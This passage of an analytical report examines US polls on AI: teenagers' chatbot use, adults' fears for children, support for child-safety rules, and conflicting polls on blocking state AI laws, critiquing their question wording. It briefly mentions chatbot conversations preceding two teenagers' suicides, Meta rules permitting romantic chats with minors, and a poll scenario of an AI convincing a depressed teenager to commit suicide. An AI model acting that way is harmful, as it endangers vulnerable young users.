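In Blue Rose's March survey, 79% of respondents were concerned that young people would find fewer job opportunities because of AI. Toscano and Stone asked parents to pick their worries about their children's future from a list, and 38% picked AI's effect on job prospects. More parents picked health (51%) and crime (50%), and about as many picked the country's political direction. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) notes that adults under 30 are the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for themselves.

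### What teenagers do with chatbots

Adults' fears for children are easier to judge if we know how children use AI. The best source is Pew's survey of teenagers, published on December 9 as *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025). Ipsos surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 for Pew from September 25 to October 9, 2025, and recruited them through parents in its probability panel.

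Of these teenagers, 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily, including 16% who used them several times a day or almost constantly. Use was more common at ages 15–17 (68%) than at 13–14 (57%), and about seven in ten Black and Hispanic teenagers used chatbots, compared with 58% of White teenagers. Pew had not asked about overall chatbot use before, so the survey can't show how fast use had grown.

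ChatGPT was the most popular chatbot, with 59% using it, followed by Gemini at 23% and Meta AI at 20%. Only 9% used Character.ai, where people talk to invented characters, but the share was 14% in households earning less than $75,000 a year and 7% in richer ones. ChatGPT use was lower in the poorer households, at 52%, than in the richer ones, at 62%.

Teenagers can confide in ChatGPT as well as Character.ai, so the small share for Character.ai doesn't show how many confided in a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that just over half of teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork and 12% had received emotional support from them. The true share for emotional support may be higher if some teenagers were reluctant to admit it in a survey that reached them through their parents.

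Teenagers were also more hopeful than adults. Pew found that more of them expected AI to affect them positively than negatively. But that question was about their own lives, and adults are also more hopeful about themselves than about everyone else.

Parents' answers suggest that children start using chatbots before their teens. In National Parents Union's *NPU Poll* (2026), 56% of 1,511 parents of K-12 public school students said their child used chatbots. The union campaigns for stricter rules on AI products for children, but its question about chatbot use was fairly neutral.

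### What adults feared for children

In YouGov's August 14–16 poll, 45% of respondents said AI had already had a negative effect on "the youngest generations", 26% said the effect was positive, 13% saw no real effect and 16% didn't know. Women (50%) were more negative than men (40%), while Democrats and Republicans differed little. Adults under 30 were the most negative, at 56%, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. Many under-30s presumably counted themselves, as well as children, among the youngest generations.

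In Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, 83% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would diminish the youngest generation's ability to think for themselves, and the share was the same among Generation Z. That is much higher than YouGov's 45%, at least partly because the questions differed. YouGov asked for an overall judgment of what AI had done so far, and people could say that it had done good. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about one specific danger. Someone who thought chatbots had helped children on the whole could still be somewhat concerned about that danger.

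In Tech Oversight's December poll, 63% of voters agreed that AI will expose young people to harmful content online and 24% disagreed. This is weaker evidence of alarm than it seems, because children can already find such content without AI, and a voter could agree while thinking AI will add little to the problem. In the same poll, 69% agreed that AI will undermine people's curiosity, problem-solving and critical thinking. That statement was about people of all ages, but the result matches Quinnipiac's finding that many adults worried about thinking skills.

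The share of respondents who thought AI would do more harm than good in education also rose, from 54% in Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll to 64% in March 2026.

### The nine-to-one result

The most lopsided results came from the Institute for Family Studies, which polled 2,000 voting-age Americans with YouGov in September. Its report, *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*, describes the news that prompted the poll. Two boys, aged 14 and 16, had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. Reuters had revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed its AI to talk romantically with minors. Senator Josh Hawley had convened a hearing on risky behavior by chatbots, and Senator Jon Husted had introduced a bill to require age checks and parental consent.

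About nine in ten respondents agreed with each of three proposals:

- a ban on chatbots that hold sexual conversations with minors
- a right for families to sue AI companies whose products contributed to harms such as suicide or addiction in their child
- a legal duty for AI companies to act in their users' best interests, like the duties of doctors and lawyers.

None of the questions mentioned a drawback, such as the cost of lawsuits or the difficulty of checking a user's age. But wording alone is unlikely to explain such broad support, particularly for the first proposal, which hardly anyone would argue against.

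Unlike the earlier questions, the fourth made people choose between two options. The institute asked which should be "a higher priority for Congress right now". One option was "preventing states from passing their own AI laws", and the institute said those laws "could burden tech companies and slow industry growth". The other was passing "guardrails to protect children" from the dangers of AI, and the institute gave suicide, addiction and sexual exploitation as examples. 90% chose the guardrails, including 89% of Trump voters and 95% of Harris voters.

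This is good evidence about priorities. The institute randomized the order of the two options, so the result doesn't come from people picking the first one they saw. If Congress could address only one of these issues, almost everyone would want it to protect children. Toscano and Hayden (2025) drew roughly that conclusion in a newspaper opinion piece that urged Congress to put children and families before "the interests of Big Tech".

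The question doesn't measure what voters thought of blocking state laws, because its two options aren't opposites. Congress could protect children and block state laws in the same bill, but a voter who wanted both, or who had no opinion about state laws, would still have had to choose one. The institute concluded that voters "clearly do not want Congress blocking states", which may be true but doesn't follow from this answer.

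The descriptions were also unbalanced. The one for guardrails listed three terrible harms they might prevent, while the one for stopping state laws mentioned benefits only to technology companies. The institute could have included an argument with wider appeal, such as that a single national standard would be simpler or would help the US compete with China. The appendix also lists the question about sexual conversations with minors first. If respondents answered in that order, they already had child abuse in mind when they set Congress's priorities.

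Only two of the 2,000 respondents answered "I don't know", another sign that the pairing made the choice unusually easy. In November, when the institute asked directly about blocking state laws, 24% were unsure, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*. The September survey may also have made it hard to answer "I don't know", since the appendix lists only the two options.

In the institute's January 2026 survey, which allowed more room for doubt, Toscano and Stone asked whether chatbots can be good friends and companions for children. Among respondents, 48% said this was mostly or totally false, 8% said it was mostly or totally true, 26% were unsure, and 19% weren't familiar with AI companions. On a separate question, 63% opposed letting children have AI friends, though some of them would allow exceptions, and 30% thought such companions were all right if they didn't replace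 human friends.

About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harms to children, but support for punishing companies depended on the harm. Seventy percent favored major fines or penalties if an AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, compared with 43% if it gave a student incorrect study help.

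## Did voters oppose a federal block on state AI laws?

Most voters opposed the federal measure when pollsters described it as a block on state AI laws. But when TechNet, a technology trade association, offered a choice between one national AI policy and 50 state policies, most voters chose the national one. Both results are from the same week in November 2025. They are compatible because people can want national rules without wanting to get rid of their state's rules.

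The dispute mattered for children as well as companies, since states wrote many of the existing rules on chatbots. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) mentions a Utah law that stops mental health chatbots from advertising to their users, and laws in several states that require AI companions to disclose that they aren't human. A federal block could have voided all of these laws.

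### Three attempts in seven months

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Under the Senate's softer version, states could still regulate AI but would lose federal broadband money if they did. On July 1, senators voted 99–1 to remove the provision. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) calls the provision the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general.

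In November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise showed interest in adding a similar measure to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual military bill, but this attempt also failed. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) reports that 36 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders on November 25 to object to the measure.

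Trump then signed an executive order in December. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as* describes it as an order to sue states that try to regulate AI and withhold funds from them. The order also directed two White House officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress, according to Toscano and Stone.

### Four polls in about a week

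Four polls measured opinion while the NDAA plan was still under consideration. The Institute for Family Studies published the first, *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025), on November 21. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) lists the questions that Morning Consult asked voters on November 22–24, and Tavern Research interviewed voters for Demand Progress on November 24–25. The largest was YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing* (2025), a single question that 14,928 adults answered on November 26.

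On that question, YouGov very probably found that 34% supported the block, 36% opposed it and 30% weren't sure. This assumes that its five percentages (14, 20, 17, 19 and 30) run from "strongly support" to "not sure", the order that YouGov's *Policy Support* (2025) used for 20 other proposals in the same week. If YouGov listed opponents first, the two sides would still be nearly tied. Either side would have a clear lead only if YouGov used an unusual order, with "not sure" in the middle.

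| Poll | Respondents | Question | "Not sure" option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, with YouGov | 1,000 voters | Support or oppose Congress adding "a provision to a military spending bill" to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence" | Yes | 19% support, 57% oppose, 24% not sure |
| TechNet, with Morning Consult | 1,978 registered voters | "A single national development policy around artificial intelligence", or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies" | No | 71% national, 29% states |
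| Demand Progress, with Tavern Research | 2,257 likely voters | On a bill to stop state AI laws: states "should be allowed to make their own laws", or should not | Yes | 35% not allowed, 52% allowed, 12% not sure |
| YouGov, for itself | 14,928 adults | Support for, or opposition to, "the federal government blocking states from passing their own laws regulating AI" | Yes, in the usual format | 34% support, 36% oppose, 30% not sure |

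### Why did YouGov find both 57% and 36% opposed?

YouGov ran the first and last polls in the table. Opponents outnumbered supporters three to one in the first, and the two sides were about even in the last.

Mentioning the military bill may have raised opposition in November, since someone with no opinion on AI laws may still dislike Congress adding an unrelated measure to a bill that funds the armed forces. But the Institute for Family Studies had found almost the same result on June 18, with 55% opposed and 18% in favor, when it asked 763 voters about blocking states "for ten years" and didn't mention the military. Either the military bill made little difference in November, or the ten-year term raised opposition about as much in June.

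The institute polled voters, whereas YouGov's own poll covered all adults, but this difference can't fully explain the gap between the results either. About two thirds of eligible Americans voted in 2024. If 57% of those voters opposed the block, those opponents alone would make up 38% of adults, more than the 36% YouGov found.

The rest of the gap is hard to explain. Earlier questions in the institute's survey may have influenced the answers, but its report gives only this question. About a quarter of respondents in one poll and 30% in the other weren't sure, so many people probably had no firm view, and small differences in wording can then have large effects. YouGov's poll had a much larger sample and a plainer question, so the institute's three-to-one margin probably overstates how strongly Americans felt.

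In its summary, the institute also overstated its results by claiming "majorities in every demographic group" against the measure. Among Harris voters, 70% were opposed and 14% were in favor. Among Trump voters, opponents clearly outnumbered supporters but were not a majority, with 43% opposed, 25% in favor and 32% unsure.

### How TechNet got 71%, and then 75%

TechNet didn't mention taking any power away from states in its question. It contrasted a "single" policy with "50 individual states mandating their own", and the latter sounds confusing whatever one thinks of state government. "Development policy" is also vague, so some voters may have imagined a plan to promote American AI rather than a measure that would stop Utah from regulating chatbots.

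The lack of a "not sure" option inflated the 71% who chose the national policy, but it doesn't explain the policy's lead. When Morning Consult asked the same people whether they agreed with statements about AI rules, between 16% and 22% said they didn't know. Even if 22% had no opinion on the main question and all of them picked the national policy, 49% would still have preferred it, compared with 29% for the states.

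Question order may also have helped. Just before the main question, respondents said how worried they were that China or other countries might be ahead in AI, and whether they agreed that a single national standard would keep American companies competitive.

Respondents then answered 12 more questions, most of which presented arguments for a national standard. They read, for example, that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills that year and that "fragmented" rules would weaken the country against its rivals. Only one of the 12 included an argument for the states, which was that federal regulation is too slow. Morning Consult then repeated the main question, and support for the national policy rose from 71% to 75%. The increase was small after so many arguments, so the wording of the choice probably mattered more than the arguments did. When TechNet (2025) announced the results, it listed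 the 75% first among its key findings and left out the 71%.

Responses to one of the 12 statements make it particularly hard to treat either figure as support for preemption. Seventy percent agreed that national standards are crucial for companies operating in several states and still leave each state free to deal with its residents' concerns. Many people who wanted a national policy evidently didn't think it had to replace state rules.

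TechNet also changed the meaning of another result. Morning Consult asked whether people agreed that state and local authorities "should not set national security standards" for AI, and 68% did. In its summary and press release, TechNet left out "national" and reported that the same 68% believed these authorities should not set "security standards". This matters because a voter can think that a city council should have no role in national security and still want the state to make AI companies protect personal data. The original statement also began by suggesting that these authorities may not know enough to spot security weaknesses, and some people may have agreed mainly with that.

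### The same pollster, the opposite result

Within a month, Morning Consult found majority support for letting states pass AI laws. Its December 17–19 poll for Tech Oversight was also of registered voters, and about as many of them had voted for Trump as in the TechNet poll. In the new poll, 57% thought states should be able to pass AI laws "so they can address local needs and concerns", 24% thought states should be prohibited from doing so, to spare companies a "patchwork of regulations", and 18% weren't sure.

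The two samples were so similar that the reversal must be due mostly to the questions. Tech Oversight's question was slanted too. It gave one side a reason about local people and the other a reason about companies. It also began with the news that Trump had recently signed an order restricting state AI laws. Later in the survey, 55% said they had little or no trust in Trump's administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, so mentioning him probably reduced support for the federal side.

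The TechNet poll didn't show much demand for a presidential order either. When Morning Consult asked who should decide on AI laws, 49% said Congress and 17% said the president. The December Fox News poll that Balara reported also found that few voters wanted the president to regulate AI.

### What happened when voters heard which party wanted the block

Demand Progress' poll shows how party labels can change people's answers. Before mentioning either party, Tavern asked whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws. Among Democrats, 57% said yes, as did 47% of Republicans, while 41% of Republicans were opposed.

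Later in the survey, respondents read that Republicans wanted to put the block in the NDAA and that Democrats opposed this, along with an argument from each side. This time 65% of Democrats, but only 32% of Republicans, agreed that the measure should stay out of the bill, widening the gap between the parties from 10 points to 33. Republicans had switched sides, with 44% agreeing instead that Congress shouldn't hold up a policy that could increase innovation and growth.

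The party labels may not be the only reason, because the later question also mentioned innovation and national security. But the switch suggests many Republicans had no strong view on state AI laws and followed their party once they knew its position.

Demand Progress said in its press release that 79% of independent voters wanted Democratic leaders to oppose the bill. But Tavern asked that question only of people who called themselves Democrats. The 79% must come from a small number of them whom Tavern's tables class as independents, perhaps because of an earlier answer, so it is almost useless as a measure of what independent voters in general think.

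### Wanting federal rules without losing state ones

TechNet's question made people choose between national and state rules. Near the end of its survey, Tavern offered two arrangements that both included national rules:

- a minimum federal standard that states could add to if they wanted, which 53% preferred
- a single national standard that states could not go beyond, which 34% preferred.

The remaining 13% weren't sure. This is the most useful question in the November polls because it separates wanting federal rules from wanting state rules removed. It also helps interpret TechNet's 71%. If about a third of voters wanted a national standard that states couldn't exceed, roughly half of the people who chose TechNet's national policy would have let states go further. This is a rough estimate because the two polls had different samples.

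Tavern also told respondents that some people think blocking state rules would make sense if a federal standard made major AI companies more transparent. Given that argument, 56% would still let states add their own rules and 31% would not.

Republicans were less consistent. They preferred the single standard by 46% to 38%, but on the next question they favored letting states add rules, by 44% to 40%.

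These answers have two weaknesses. Respondents gave them after the questions about the parties, which may have pushed Democrats toward the states and Republicans away from them. Also, only 1,529 of the original 2,257 respondents answered the question about the two arrangements. The rest probably quit partway through, and those who stayed may have cared more about politics.

### Did the pattern hold in 2026?

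In January 2026, the Institute for Family Studies published a larger survey by Toscano and Stone of almost 6,200 people in a national sample and six states. They acknowledged that the institute had repeatedly warned against preemption, but said they had worded every question as neutrally as they could. They cited respondents who complained that the survey was biased in *favor* of AI, but a few annoyed comments don't show that a questionnaire is neutral, especially when they come from people who, by the report's own account, hate AI.

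In their national sample, 62% of voters believed that state governments should be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home, slightly more than the 57% who had opposed the block in November. But as the report describes the question, voters did not have to choose between state rules and a national standard, so the result doesn't show which they would prefer.

The survey also included an experiment. Each respondent heard about one hypothetical candidate for Congress, with a randomly chosen party and position on AI, and said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. One position was support for limiting state AI regulation. Because assignment was random, differences between the groups should be due to the candidates' positions, although people are not very good at predicting their own votes.

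Republicans nationwide were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state AI regulation. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republicans were strongly negative about such candidates, while in the states where he did worst, they favored Republican candidates with that position. These results are much more mixed than the "overwhelming bipartisan opposition" that Toscano and Stone say the institute's three 2025 polls found. One of those polls, the September one, asked about Congress's priorities rather than whether to block state laws.

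The federal government did better when people were asked who should take the lead on regulating AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adults from a probability panel, conducted between February 17 and March 20. In it, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose state governments, and 33% weren't sure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want federal leadership (57% to 47%), even though a Republican was president and Democrats were more opposed to preemption. They presumably wanted stronger federal rules but didn't see them as a reason to block state laws.

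An earlier poll seemed to find the reverse. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* cites a May 2025 survey by Echelon Insights for Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of technology. In it, 53% of likely voters trusted state and local leaders more than politicians in Congress to regulate AI appropriately. But people can distrust the politicians in Congress and still think the federal government should be the one to regulate AI.

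By June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had proposed a narrower preemption bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which opposes the bill, published polls from the two representatives' districts and said the polls showed widespread opposition to it.

That month, the AI Policy Institute gave likely voters three options instead of two. Half said states should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation, which was the most popular option among both Democrats (54%) and Republicans (47%). Another 20% said states should be allowed to set their own rules, 16% said states should not be allowed to regulate AI, and 14% weren't sure.

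In its report on the survey, the AI Policy Institute added the 50% to the 20% and concluded that 70% wanted states to keep some authority, at least for now. That is correct, but it would be just as fair to add the 50% to the 16% and conclude that two thirds would accept an end to state regulation, either now or once Congress acts. The 20% is also far below the 53% in Tavern's poll who would let states go beyond a federal minimum. The AI Policy Institute didn't offer that choice, so people who wanted both federal and state rules may have chosen the middle option as the closest match. It is therefore unclear how many voters would want states to keep regulating AI after Congress passed its own law.

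Far fewer people supported blocking state AI laws before Congress had passed anything, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. In Tavern's poll, 35% said states shouldn't be allowed to make AI laws when the only other option was to allow them. When people could also choose to let states act until Congress did, 16% overall and 20% of Republicans wanted to bar them.
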